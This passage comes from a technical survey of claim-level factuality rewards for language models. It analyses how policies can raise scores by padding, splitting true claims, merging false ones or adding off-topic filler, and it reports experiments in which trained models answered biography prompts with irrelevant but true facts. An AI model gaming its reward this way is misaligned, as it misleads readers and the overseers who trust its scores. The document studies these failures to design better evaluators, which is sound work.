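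Summing claim scores rewards padding, splitting true claims and merging false ones. An empty answer scores 0, so it beats any answer whose penalties outweigh its rewards. Raising the penalty to W = 2 lowers the original answer's score to −2, worse than an empty answer, but merging its four errors into one raises the score to +4. A heavier penalty for false claims therefore increases the gain from merging them.

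Chen and colleagues use smoothed precision, S/(T+1), because it avoids a division by zero when an answer has no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that, as a side effect, the score at a given precision P increases with the number of claims, because the formula equals P × T/(T+1). This weakens the incentive to stop after one safe statement, which now scores only 0.5. Splitting every claim in two, whether true or false, also raises the score slightly, for example from 6/11 (0.55) to 12/21 (0.57). The threshold for adding a claim drops slightly, from S/T to S/(T+1).

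The second part of their reward is a bonus of λ log(1+S), where λ sets its weight. False claims don't reduce it, so merging them has no effect on this term, while padding and splitting truths both raise it. Take λ = 0.1 for illustration. The ten-claim answer then gains from any new claim with a probability above 0.47, compared with 0.55 under smoothed precision alone. The logarithm might seem to make the bonus harmless in long answers, since each further true claim adds less. But a single claim also changes the precision of a long answer less, and the two effects shrink at about the same rate. For long answers the threshold settles near

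P² / (P + λ)

or 0.51 when P is 0.6. A long answer can therefore gain from claims that are less reliable than the ones it already contains. In the configuration that Chen and colleagues released, λ is 0, according to Amatya and colleagues, which leaves smoothing as the only part of the claim count that favours detail.

Chen and colleagues knew that a bonus for detail could reward irrelevant detail. Their extreme example is a model that answers every question by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article. To prevent this, the third part of the reward is a fixed bonus given when a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer. The judge gives a single yes or no for the whole answer, so padding doesn't reduce the bonus unless it changes that verdict.

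*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that adding rewards together without giving any of them priority can favour an easy secondary goal over the main one, even when each reward measures something legitimate. Its opening example combines a reward for correct mathematics with one for short answers. In claim-level scoring, the detail bonus is one such goal, because splitting a known fact in two raises S as much as getting another fact right.

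F1@K handles silence better than precision does, but it encourages guessing. While S is below K, precision is S/T and recall is S/K, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

An added claim raises the expected score when p > S/(T+K), which is half the current score. Since the score can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed one half. With K = 10, the ten-claim answer gains from any claim that has more than a 30 percent chance of being supported, and with K = 20, from any above 20 percent. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, the untrained model's biographies averaged about 28 claims, 12 of them supported, and K was 20. An answer with those counts would gain from any claim with more than a 25 percent chance of support.

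Once S reaches K, recall is full and the score becomes 2P/(P+1). This depends only on precision, so the threshold for adding a guess jumps to approximately P. With K = 10, if nine of an answer's fifteen claims are true, adding a guess with a 40 percent chance of being true raises the expected score. After one more true claim, the same guess would lower it. Padding, splitting true claims and merging false ones raise the score both below and above K.

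### Scores that depend on every claim

All-or-nothing scoring gives 1 if every claim is true and 0 otherwise. With a perfect verifier, splitting or merging claims doesn't change the score, because a list of claims is entirely true exactly when their conjunction is true. Adding claims that are certain to be true doesn't help either. But each uncertain claim lowers the chance of scoring 1. An answer with fifty independent claims, each 98 percent likely to be true, has only a 36 percent chance. The policy therefore does best by saying very little, and once an answer contains one error, it has no incentive to avoid a second.

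Taking the minimum over claims gives the same result if the verdicts are just true or false. If the verifier returns probabilities, the minimum again depends on the segmentation. Two independent claims with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 have a minimum of 0.7, but merged into a single claim they have a probability of 0.56. So the minimum rewards splitting and punishes merging. Padding has no effect, and dropping the weakest claim raises the score.

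A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, but otherwise it behaves like an average, so adding a high-scoring subclaim can raise it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses one in a reward for the decomposition itself. A judge scores each subclaim on criteria such as whether a reader could find evidence for it without further context, and the reward is the geometric mean of those scores. A subclaim that isn't a complete, verifiable statement gets zero. A subclaim that fails only the test of being useful for retrieval gets 0.6. Together with one perfect subclaim it yields a reward of 0.77, and adding a second perfect subclaim raises that to 0.84.

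Grouping claims is a compromise between averaging them and all-or-nothing scoring. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines rewards in which a judge checks an answer against a list of weighted criteria. Under the usual weighted mean, an answer that misses a critical criterion can compensate by meeting easier ones. One alternative treats a group of criteria as a single item that passes only if all of them are met. Easy criteria then can't compensate for a missed critical one in the same group, but someone has to choose the groups. If an evaluator put the ten claims of the example into five pairs and required both claims in a pair to be true, the score would be anywhere from 1/5 to 3/5, depending on how the errors were distributed among the pairs. That variation is tolerable when the evaluator fixes the groups in advance. If the groups follow the sentences of the answer, the policy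 can raise its score by putting its errors next to each other.

### Claims with stated probabilities

Some systems have the policy attach a probability to each claim, which should make it possible to reward honesty about uncertainty instead of silence. The usual tool is a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. A common choice is squared error, or the Brier score. If the policy states q, the loss is (q − 1)² when the claim is true and q² when it is false. For a claim with true probability p, the honest report q = p has an expected loss of

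p(1 − p)

and no other report does better.

Suppose the answer makes two independent claims, each with probability p. If the policy joins them with "and", the compound claim has probability p², and an honest report has an expected loss of p²(1 − p²). This is p(1 + p) times the expected loss on each separate claim, p(1 − p). Merging therefore lowers the average loss when p(1 + p) < 1, or p is below (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. It lowers the total loss when p(1 + p) < 2, which is true for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

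| p | Average loss, two claims | Total loss, two claims | Loss, merged claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2100 | 0.4200 | 0.0819 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.5000 | 0.1875 |
| 0.8 | 0.1600 | 0.3200 | 0.2304 |
| 0.9 | 0.0900 | 0.1800 | 0.1539 |

At p = 0.5, merging claims lowers the loss because a policy can be more certain whether the compound claim is true than whether each part is. If ten independent claims each have an even chance of being true, the probability that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024, and the compound claim's expected loss is about 0.001. A policy that writes all ten as one sentence and honestly rates it 0.1 percent likely gets an almost perfect score. The reader gets a sentence that is almost certainly false, with no indication of which parts might be true.

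Properness doesn't rule this out, because its definition takes the claim as given and compares only the probabilities the policy could assign to it. The honest probabilities here are 0.5 for each separate claim and 0.25 for the merged one, and the rule encourages the policy to report all three. A policy that also chooses the claims can lower its expected loss by choosing ones whose truth value is easy to predict. Training on average squared error alone would favour truisms, obvious falsehoods and long conjunctions, with accurate probabilities for each.

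*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) addresses a one-claim version of the problem. It trains models to answer a question and state their confidence, and notes that a model might give answers certain to be wrong in order to keep its calibration loss small. The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier loss. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

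This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. If a correct answer earns one point and the penalty is logarithmic, an honest answer with less than about a 65 percent chance of being right has a negative expected reward, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded rule.

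Their proof covers one answer to one question, and the question fixes what the policy has to be right about. If an evaluator applied the same reward to each claim in a long answer, merging claims would no longer increase the total reward. Two claims with p = 0.5 would earn 0.25 each, while the merged claim would earn 0.0625. But the policy would again have an incentive to split claims and pad the answer, since every truism would earn a full point.

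### Total and average accuracy in epistemology

Epistemic utility theory, a branch of philosophy that evaluates beliefs by measures such as their closeness to the truth, has run into the same problem. Its standard arguments compare belief states about one fixed set of propositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the agenda. In *Epistemic Expansions* (2015), Jennifer Carr asked what happens when the agenda changes, for instance when someone acquires a new concept and can then be more or less confident in new propositions.

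If the score is the sum of each belief's penalty for distance from the truth, any new uncertain belief makes it worse. Having no opinions then counts as perfect, and a rational person would have opinions only about tautologies and other certainties.

Averaging works little better. In Carr's example, someone is 80 percent confident of one truth, then considers a second question and becomes 60 percent confident of the right answer. They seem to know more, but their average squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.10. The average error they should expect, given their own uncertainty, also rises, from 0.16 to 0.20, so they would prefer to forget the second question. Rewarding a policy for precision likewise gives it an incentive to leave out its less certain claims.

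Carr is more sympathetic to adding up rewards for accuracy. Under this rule, every new belief raises the total unless it is as wrong as possible, and a larger set of beliefs beats a smaller one that it contains, even if the additions include full confidence in both a proposition and its negation. This rewards inventing concepts. For example, you could call your friend Rachel "Srachel" on Tuesdays and gain a new set of propositions about Srachel. Carr replies that the new name may not draw any new distinction between possible states of the world, and that if it does, the extra clutter doesn't bother an ideal reasoner. Neither reply helps an evaluator much, because a verifier that judges claims one at a time won't detect when two of them draw the same distinction, and clutter does bother human readers.

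Adding up rewards also leads to an epistemic version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that for any seemingly good world there is a better one containing only barely decent lives. In *Repugnant Accuracy*, Brian Talbot compares near-certainty about all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with a vast number of faint inklings, each about whether there is a particle at some arbitrary place and time. If accuracy simply adds up, enough inklings are worth more than the wisdom.

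Richard Pettigrew, who treats sets of beliefs much as population ethics treats sets of people, accepts this conclusion. As Talbot reports the argument, every way of avoiding the conclusion has equally implausible consequences. Under averaging, someone who knows a single fact for certain does as well as someone omniscient. If only beliefs above 0.9 confidence count as valuable, adding enough true beliefs held at 0.89 is worse than adding one complete error. If the total has diminishing returns, as with a logarithmic bonus, two sets of beliefs with equal totals still tie, however trivial one set is. And if each belief counts for less as the set grows, adding a few bad beliefs can be better than adding many good ones.

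Talbot responds by proposing that accuracy about boring matters has no value, or infinitely less than accuracy about interesting ones. Core, a method that weights claims by how informative they are, applies a related idea to factuality scores. The drawback, as Talbot explains, is that if boring beliefs have no value, accuracy gives no reason to keep them coherent. Similarly, a claim with zero weight doesn't affect the reward whether it is true or false, so the policy has no incentive to get it right.

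Pettigrew also argues that judgements of rationality should compare only states of belief about the same propositions, even if states about different propositions can be compared in value. An evaluator following this rule would fix the list of claims before the policy answers.

### What a segmentation-proof rule would need

A rule is segmentation-proof if expressing the same content in more or fewer claims leaves the score unchanged. Carr's last proposal, to reward beliefs only for doing better than chance, is a step in this direction. An evaluator might score each claim by how far its squared error falls below that of a report of 0.5. Two claims with even chances then score zero, as they should. But their conjunction, with an honest report of 0.25, scores 0.0625 even though it reflects no knowledge. To remove that gain, the evaluator has to compare the conjunction with a report of 0.25,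 which requires knowing that it has two parts. Carr notes the general problem that "chance" depends on which possibilities one starts from.

Information theory offers a measure that does add up correctly. Probabilities obey the rule

log P(A and B) = log P(A) + log P(B given A)

so if a claim's weight is −log₂ of its probability, in bits, the weight of a compound equals the weight of its first part plus the weight of the second part given the first. Suppose a fixed reference model gives the botanist Ilse Marrant a 1/16 chance of being Belgian, gives a Belgian a 1/4 chance of having been born in Ghent, and treats everyone born in Ghent as Belgian. "She was Belgian" carries 4 bits and "she was born in Ghent" adds 2. In the opposite order, Ghent carries 6 bits and Belgian adds none. A single claim that combines the two carries 6.

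If the ten claims in the example carry equal information and the evaluator computes precision by weighting each claim by its bits, all three rewrites still score 60 percent. The truisms weigh almost nothing, the halves of each true claim together weigh as much as the original, and the merged error weighs as much as the four it replaced. A repeated claim also weighs nothing, because its probability is 1 given what came before.

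Weighted precision is still an average, so it favours leaving out uncertain claims. A weighted sum avoids this. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which a claim about fundamental physics earns 10 points if true and loses 20 if false, while a claim about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park earns 1 or loses 2. The ratio is the same, so a claim on either subject is worth making when it is more than two thirds likely to be true. Scaling the points by how informative a claim is would keep that threshold and give truisms no points.

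The method fails when a compound claim is partly true. If a true claim of 6 bits and a false one of 5 bits get a single verdict, all 11 bits count as false. With a perfect verifier, the policy has no reason to write such compounds, but real verifiers sometimes miss the false part. Different decomposers will also still give the same text different scores. David Miller's weather forecasts show that splitting claims more finely can't resolve this. Suppose all eight combinations of hot, rainy and windy are equally likely. Forecast A then contains 3 bits in either vocabulary, but 2 of them are true in the ordinary vocabulary and none are true in the Minnesotan one. The choice of vocabulary changes how an answer's information is divided into true and false parts, though not the total.

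An evaluator could avoid dividing the answer by treating it as one claim, which earns all its bits if everything in it is true and none otherwise. A policy can't game this rule by changing where claims begin and end, but the rule is as harsh as all-or-nothing scoring and rewards gambling. If the policy has no more information than the reference model, an answer with probability p of being true has an expected score of −p log₂ p. This is highest at p = 1/e, so the policy does best with answers that have about a 37 percent chance of being true.

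Merging claims can also lower the expected loss when the policy is scored on stated probabilities. Two independent claims, each with an even chance of being true, have a total expected logarithmic loss of 2 bits. Their conjunction has an expected loss of only 0.81 bits, because a single verdict of "false" doesn't show which part failed. The expected loss stays at 2 bits only if the policy has to give a probability for each of the four possible combinations of true and false, and ten claims have 1,024 combinations.

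The last difficulty is that the weights measure surprise, which is a poor guide to importance. Talbot gives the phone number that a stranger's grandparents had in 1972 as one example of something hardly worth knowing. If all seven-digit numbers are equally likely, stating it correctly carries about 23 bits. Stating whether a drug works carries at most 1 bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

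## Padding with trivial, repeated and off-topic truths

The easiest claims to pad an answer with are truths that take no knowledge of the subject. A padded claim can be trivial, it can repeat an earlier claim, or it can be true of something the question didn't ask about. An evaluator needs a different comparison to catch each of these. Suppose a policy adds one of the following claims to the biography of the Belgian botanist Ilse Marrant:

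| Added claim | Could a reader guess it from the question? | Does it follow from another claim? | Is it about Ilse Marrant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse Marrant knew other people | yes | no | yes |
| Ilse Marrant came from Belgium | no | yes | yes |
| Orchids grow on every continent except Antarctica | no | no | no |

A useful claim would get the answers no, no and yes. Each of these three claims differs from that pattern in only one column, so a filter that checks a single column lets two of them through.

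*Copying Is Not Grounding*, a paper on training models to write long answers from sources, includes a filter of this kind. Its "vacuity test" checks each sentence against the question alone and removes sentences that are trivially true. A paraphrase of an informative sentence should pass this test as easily as the original. The sentence about orchids should also pass, since nothing in a request for a biography implies it.

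The categories overlap a little. "Ilse Marrant was a person" follows from "she was a botanist", so a filter for repetition would catch it here, but not in an answer that doesn't say what she did.

### Models tuned to pad

In *CORE* (2025, first posted in 2024), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues trained models to write almost nothing but padding, to find out how much it can raise a score. They began with hand-written answers about five people, in two styles. Uninformative answers consist of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "Song Kang won't live forever". Repetitive answers state one easy fact, such as that the actor Emmett Skilton comes from New Zealand, twenty times in different words. Mistral-7B-Instruct used these examples to write more answers of both kinds, and the researchers fine-tuned Mistral and the much smaller GPT-2 to imitate them. The fine-tuned models then produced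 padded text when given an ordinary request for a biography.

They scored the biographies with FActScore and SAFE, then repeated the scoring with their own filter, Core, placed between the decomposer and the verifier. The figures are factual precision in percent.

| Biographies by | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
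| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

Under plain FActScore, GPT-2 writing trivial sentences scores 28 points higher than Mistral writing real biographies. GPT-2 can write such sentences without knowing anything about the person. Repetition did not work for it, probably because, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, a model has to know something true about a person before it can gain by repeating it.

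VeriScore skips unverifiable statements, which should exclude many empty ones. In a test on texts about places, it scored Mistral's uninformative answers lower than its normal ones (67.4 percent against 78.7 percent), but its repetitive answers scored as high as the normal ones (78.9 percent). Adding Core lowered the uninformative answers to 5.1 percent and the repetitive ones to 12.7 percent, while the normal ones lost less than two points.

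No reader would mistake these texts for biographies, but a second experiment is closer to what a policy might produce. Jiang and colleagues took Mistral's normal biographies, had GPT-3.5 falsify each supported claim with a probability of one half, and merged the results back into readable text. They then appended sentences from the padding models. Corruption lowered the average FActScore from 54.0 to 47.7 percent. Adding six uninformative sentences raised it to 54.2 percent, just above the originals, and adding ten raised it to 57.0 percent. With repetitive sentences, it took eight to pass the originals' score. With Core, the originals scored 49.6 percent, and the corrupted versions stayed between 41.0 and 43.1 percent however much padding followed.

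On culture and entertainment topics, where the original answers scored 81.5 percent and the corrupted ones 72.4, overtaking took fifty appended sentences. The arithmetic of averages accounts for part of the difference. To lift an answer with T claims from a precision of P to a precision of Q, a policy has to add

n = T(Q − P) / (1 − Q)

claims that are certain to be true. For the biographies n is about 14 percent of T, and for the entertainment answers about 49 percent. Padding is cheapest where the graded model knows least.

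### How Core chooses which claims count

Core shortens the decomposer's list of claims before the verifier checks it. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a short text describes Adil Rami as a professional football player, a centre-forward and part of a football squad. The decomposer returns nine claims, seven of which are versions of "he is a professional footballer", including "he plays football" twice. The centre-forward claim is false because Rami is a defender, so plain precision is 8/9, or 89 percent.

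Core first uses an entailment model, a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model checks each claim against the sentence it came from, since decomposers sometimes produce claims that the text doesn't support. It also compares the claims with each other, and if one claim follows from another, Core can keep at most one of the two.

The next step gives every claim a weight for informativeness. For this Core needs a list of *bleached* claims, which are true of practically everything in the domain. The list for biographies has nine, among them that the person exists, breathes, is famous and has some abilities. A second model estimates the probability of a claim c given a bleached claim h, and the weight is

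w(c) = min over h of −log p(c | h)

Taking the minimum means that a claim gets a low weight if any one bleached claim makes it likely. "Rami is a centre-forward" is improbable if we know only that Rami is famous, so it gets a high weight. Core is meant to exclude claims that a bleached claim entails. It gives them zero weight and subtracts a small constant from all weights, which makes theirs negative.

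What remains is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. Let xᵢ be 1 if Core keeps claim i and 0 if it doesn't. Core then maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair in conflict, and to the condition that at least a chosen share of the kept claims follow from their source sentences. In the Rami example it keeps four claims: he is a professional, he is a football player, he is a centre-forward, and he belongs to a squad. Three are true, and precision drops to 75 percent.

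The weights also decide what happens when the decomposer returns both a compound claim and its parts. The compound entails each part, so it conflicts with both. Core keeps the compound c₁ and drops the parts c₂ and c₃ whenever

P(c₁) < P(c₂) × P(c₃)

because the compound's weight then exceeds the sum of theirs. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. A policy that doesn't know how the coin landed writes that it landed heads and tails, and the decomposer returns the whole statement along with "it landed heads" and "it landed tails". One of the parts has to be true, so scoring the parts gives 50 percent. But the compound is impossible, its weight is enormous, and Core keeps it alone, which gives a score of zero. Listing every possible answer no longer earns partial credit.

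This depends on the decomposer returning the compound claim. If the policy writes in one paragraph that the coin landed heads and in another that it landed tails, a decomposer that works sentence by sentence returns only the two parts. They contradict each other, but neither follows from the other, so the conflict rule doesn't apply and the score is 50 percent again.

### What still gets past Core

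Core uses its weights only to choose claims. Every claim it keeps counts equally in the final precision, however informative it is. A policy can therefore pad with claims that are only slightly informative, such as "Ilse Marrant travelled abroad at some point". The bit-weighted precision of the previous section would give such a claim a fraction of the credit. Mistral's uninformative texts about places still scored 53.7 percent under FActScore with Core, so some nearly empty claims seem to pass the filter.

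Off-topic truths are a bigger gap. "Orchids grow on every continent except Antarctica" does not follow from Ilse Marrant existing and breathing, or from any other bleached claim about people. Jiang and colleagues describe an optional extra factor that sets a claim's weight to zero when a language model judges its source sentence irrelevant. With that factor, Core makes all three comparisons, but it then also depends on one more fallible judge.

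Core's performance on ordinary text is also hard to judge. For medical questions, it lowered SAFE's score for Mistral's normal answers from 83.4 to 71.3 percent, and there are no human verdicts to establish which figure is more accurate. The decomposer may create some of the padding that Core removes. It split Mistral's unprompted answer about North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, into claims such as "Wild pigs are one of the resources available on the island" and "They consume wild pigs", along with fragments like "In the 1970s". Core changed that answer's precision by more than 80 percent.

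In the only human check on natural answers, a single annotator rated 40 answers. Core had removed few claims from half of them and many from the other half. Average repetitiveness was 2.80 in the first half and 2.85 in the second, and average triviality was 1.50 and 1.70. Jiang and colleagues read this as a good correlation, but the 0.05 difference in repetitiveness is close to zero.

The more serious gap for training is that their models learned to imitate padded examples, not to raise a score that already included Core. A policy trained to raise that score could learn to produce whatever the entailment models misjudge, such as paraphrases different enough to pass as new facts.

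### Meta's reward and the facts about immigration law

Chen and colleagues at Meta trained models against a claim-level score and saw off-topic padding early. When they asked one of their first models who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on VeriScore for both precision and detail.

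The reward they settled on combines the parts described in the previous sections. An answer that doesn't follow the required format, with the reasoning and the final answer each in their own tags, receives −1. Any other answer receives

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

where S and T cover the final answer only, and J is 1 if the judge prefers it to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The judge during training was the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they started from.

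Chen and colleagues trained separate models with different terms switched on. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
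| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points and increased the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o rated the answers lower. Adding a small bonus for detail raised both precision and detail, while the win rate fell to 36.9 percent. The answers gained an average of 8.3 supported claims and only 0.4 unsupported ones, so about 95 percent of the net addition was true. Adding real knowledge about the subject would be expected to reduce accuracy somewhat, because a model tends to state first the facts it is most likely to get right. The researchers found that the answers contained general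 statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

Adding the judge raised the win rate to 54.4 percent and lowered precision by only 1.6 points compared with the precision-only reward. When the detail bonus was weighted ten times more heavily, though, the model wrote 88 percent more supported claims than the untrained model, and the win rate fell back to 45.7 percent. The reward still included the judge's term, but the detail bonus outweighed it. Chen and colleagues chose the version with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1 as their main model.

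Their direct preference optimisation on pairs chosen by precision had a similar effect. It raised precision by 22.8 points over the untrained model, but the win rate was 37.8 percent.

The win rate measures relevance only indirectly, because GPT-4o's preference covers the whole answer, including its style and organisation. Chen and colleagues did not count irrelevant claims or have people read the answers. Still, the pattern across the six rows is hard to explain without padding, since precision and the number of true claims both rose as the answers got less useful.

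A bonus of 0.1 restrains padding more in some answers than in others. An answer with 40 claims, 29 of them supported, which is about what the main model writes, would need about 21 extra truths to make up for losing the judge's approval. The ten-claim answer of the previous section, with six claims true, would need between three and four. The bonus protects least when the policy has almost no information about the subject. A draft with ten guesses, two of them right, earns 0.18 from the first term, or 0.28 with the judge's approval. An honest statement that the model has no information contains no claims and earns nothing from that term, while ten truths about immigration law earn 0.91.

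Answers of this last kind are arguably better than ten guesses, because they mislead nobody about Leon Wildes. They are worse than a plain admission of ignorance, which is just as informative and quicker to read. But they score higher than both under this reward.

### The October 2026 reproduction

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with Chen and colleagues' method and four others. To count irrelevant claims, they had a language model label every claim in the answers as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. They call a claim *filler* if it is irrelevant and VeriScore finds it supported.

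Four of the five methods produced full-length answers. Between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies contained filler, depending on the method. In the model trained with Meta's reward, biographies with more filler claims tended to receive higher rewards.

In most of the examples, the model had little to say about the person in question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information and explained what garden designers do, mentioning climate, soil and the designer Gertrude Jekyll. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, the same as 13 supported claims out of 13. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model gave facts about the Shaolin Temple (0.84), and asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the career of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa (0.67). These examples all come from a first run, in which the researchers had left the judge's term out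 of the reward. When they repeated the training with the full reward, filler and reward were still related. The judge preferred the new model's answers to the untrained model's about a third of the time, which accounted for 0.03 of an average reward of about 0.3.

VeriScore also credited repeated claims. In a biography of the journalist Jessie Mae Brown Beavers generated by another method, it twice extracted the claim that she was a community leader, with a trivial difference in wording, and counted both versions as supported.

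Amatya and colleagues recomputed precision without the irrelevant claims to see how much filler contributes to published scores. In the table below, FLAME is a training method that uses pairs of answers ranked by factual precision, and KnowRL is a training method that rewards correct short answers and factual reasoning.

| Model | Biographies (%) | After filter | General instructions (%) | After filter |
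|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| Meta's reward | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 29.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| *FactAlign* | 34.3 | 28.4 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 47.1 |

The drops range from 4 to 7 points on biographies and from 11 to 15 on general instructions. The untrained model had the largest drop on biographies, so a good part of the filler was there before training with any of these methods. The model trained with Meta's reward had filler in 36 percent of its biographies, the low end of the range. The filter caused it the smallest drop on biographies, but the largest on general instructions.

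Amatya and colleagues describe their results as reward hacking. They show that filler raises the reward, but not that training taught the model to produce it, and this training run could hardly have taught it that. The run lasted 400 steps, 11 percent of the published number, and adjusted only a small add-on to the model's weights (a "LoRA adapter"), while the original adjusted all the weights. The average reward barely moved, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21 in the original, and the number of supported claims fell. The researchers had predicted a much smaller gain than the published one, and say the run tests only a tenth of the training budget.

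The filter also removes too much. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed, the filter was correct on 99 percent of the claims it had kept but only 55 percent of those it had removed. Their instructions told them to choose "irrelevant" when in doubt, so the filter's true accuracy on removed claims is, if anything, below 55 percent. The drops in the table are therefore upper bounds, and the real ones could be much smaller. Relevance is also a matter of degree. The labelling rules count a statement mainly about a related person or organisation as irrelevant to a biography, but a reader of Michael Collins's biography may need a sentence on what Apollo 11 did.

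Chen and colleagues trained for long enough to change the model's behaviour, but judged relevance only through overall preference. Amatya and colleagues measured relevance claim by claim, but in a model that had barely changed. Together, the two studies make it likely that a precision reward without a strong relevance term increases off-topic padding. Counting filler before and after a full-length training run would show by how much.

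### Weighting claims by importance

An evaluator who can't recognise all padding could try to make it count for less. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o read the question and label each claim in the answer as vital, okay or less important, regardless of whether it is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that the sources support. If a model is asked how many planets the solar system has, wrongly answers "nine" and then lists the planets with many correct details, it gets a high FActScore, but its VITAL precision depends on the number it gave.

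They tested this on 6,733 questions. For each, a language model wrote a normal answer, a version that falsified the most important piece of information, and a version that left it out. On questions with a single right answer, falsifying that information lowered FActScore from 82.6 to 76.6 percent and VITAL precision from 72.8 to 48.7 percent.

The labels also show how much of a normal answer could count as padding. Answers to these questions contained 22.4 claims on average, of which 4.3 were vital and 10.4 were less important. Trivial and off-topic additions should mostly be labelled less important, so they would not affect VITAL precision. In one of Wanner and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o gives the lowest label to the opening claim that something "is a song".

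Repeating true vital claims, however, can raise VITAL precision, because the repeats are presumably vital too. An answer with four vital claims, three of them true, has a VITAL precision of 75 percent. If it rewords and repeats the three true claims, and the decomposer returns both versions, the score rises to 6/7, or 86 percent. Core's conflict rule would prevent this if it ran before the labelling.

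A policy could also leave out vital claims. Removing the key information from answers lowered VITAL precision only from 72.8 to 72.2 percent, because the metric can't penalise a missing claim. A stricter version flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported. It flagged 90 percent of the falsified answers but only 42 percent of those missing the key information, slightly fewer than the 45 percent of normal answers it flagged. Wanner and colleagues therefore add a recall measure built from source documents, which fell from 52.4 to 27.5 percent when the key information was missing. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also assigns importance levels to reference facts and measures whether answers include the most important ones.

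The labels distinguish between claims much less well for open-ended requests. In biographies and similar answers, GPT-4o labelled an average of 11.3 of 29.0 claims as vital, and falsifying the most important one lowered VITAL precision by only 7.3 points, compared with 4.8 for FActScore. It isn't obvious whether someone's birthplace matters more than their occupation, and a policy could pad a biography with easy facts that a labeller would accept as vital. Numerical weights for the three labels might help, but Wanner and colleagues leave open how to choose them.

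### Weighting claims by risk

A more definite answer in medicine is to weight each claim by the harm it could do. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) do this in *VETSCORE* for answers to veterinarians. A language model rates each claim from 1 to 5 by how much harm would follow if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. A separate model call checks whether the excerpts cited in the answer support the claim. The paper treats filters like Core's as unsuitable here because they might discard a dangerous claim, and it cites a medical study in which Core and VeriScore often left claims out.

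If claim j has a harm rating wⱼ, and vⱼ is 1 when the excerpts support it and 0 when they don't, the normalised score is

1 − Σ wⱼᵖ(1 − vⱼ) / Σ wⱼᵖ

with p = 2.426. This odd exponent makes a claim rated 5 weigh as much as four claims rated 1, 2, 3 and 4 together, about 50 times as much as a claim rated 1.

Harmless filler barely raises a score under these weights. Suppose an answer gives two drug doses, both rated 5, and the excerpts support only one. It scores 50 percent. Adding ten supported claims rated 1, such as the year of a cited study, raises the weighted score to 55 percent, while ordinary precision would rise to 92. But adding ten supported doses for drugs the vet didn't ask about, also rated 5, raises the weighted score to 92 percent too. Kartáč and colleagues deliberately made the weights independent of the question, so off-topic claims count in full, and padding about the most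 dangerous subjects raises the score most. Repeating the one supported dose works equally well.

They also report an absolute score, Σ wⱼᵖ(1 − vⱼ), which adds up the unsupported harm without dividing by anything. Supported claims add zero to this sum, so true padding can't improve it. However, an empty answer gets a perfect score, and Kartáč and colleagues note that their method doesn't cover omissions.

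The absolute score is also the only one that the weights clearly improved. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, its correlation with scores derived from veterinary experts rose from 0.68 to 0.75 when the harm ratings were included. For the normalised score over a whole answer, the correlation was 0.80 with the ratings and 0.81 without. The experts agreed only moderately about harm (0.467, where 1 is perfect agreement), and more about whether an excerpt supports a claim (0.623).

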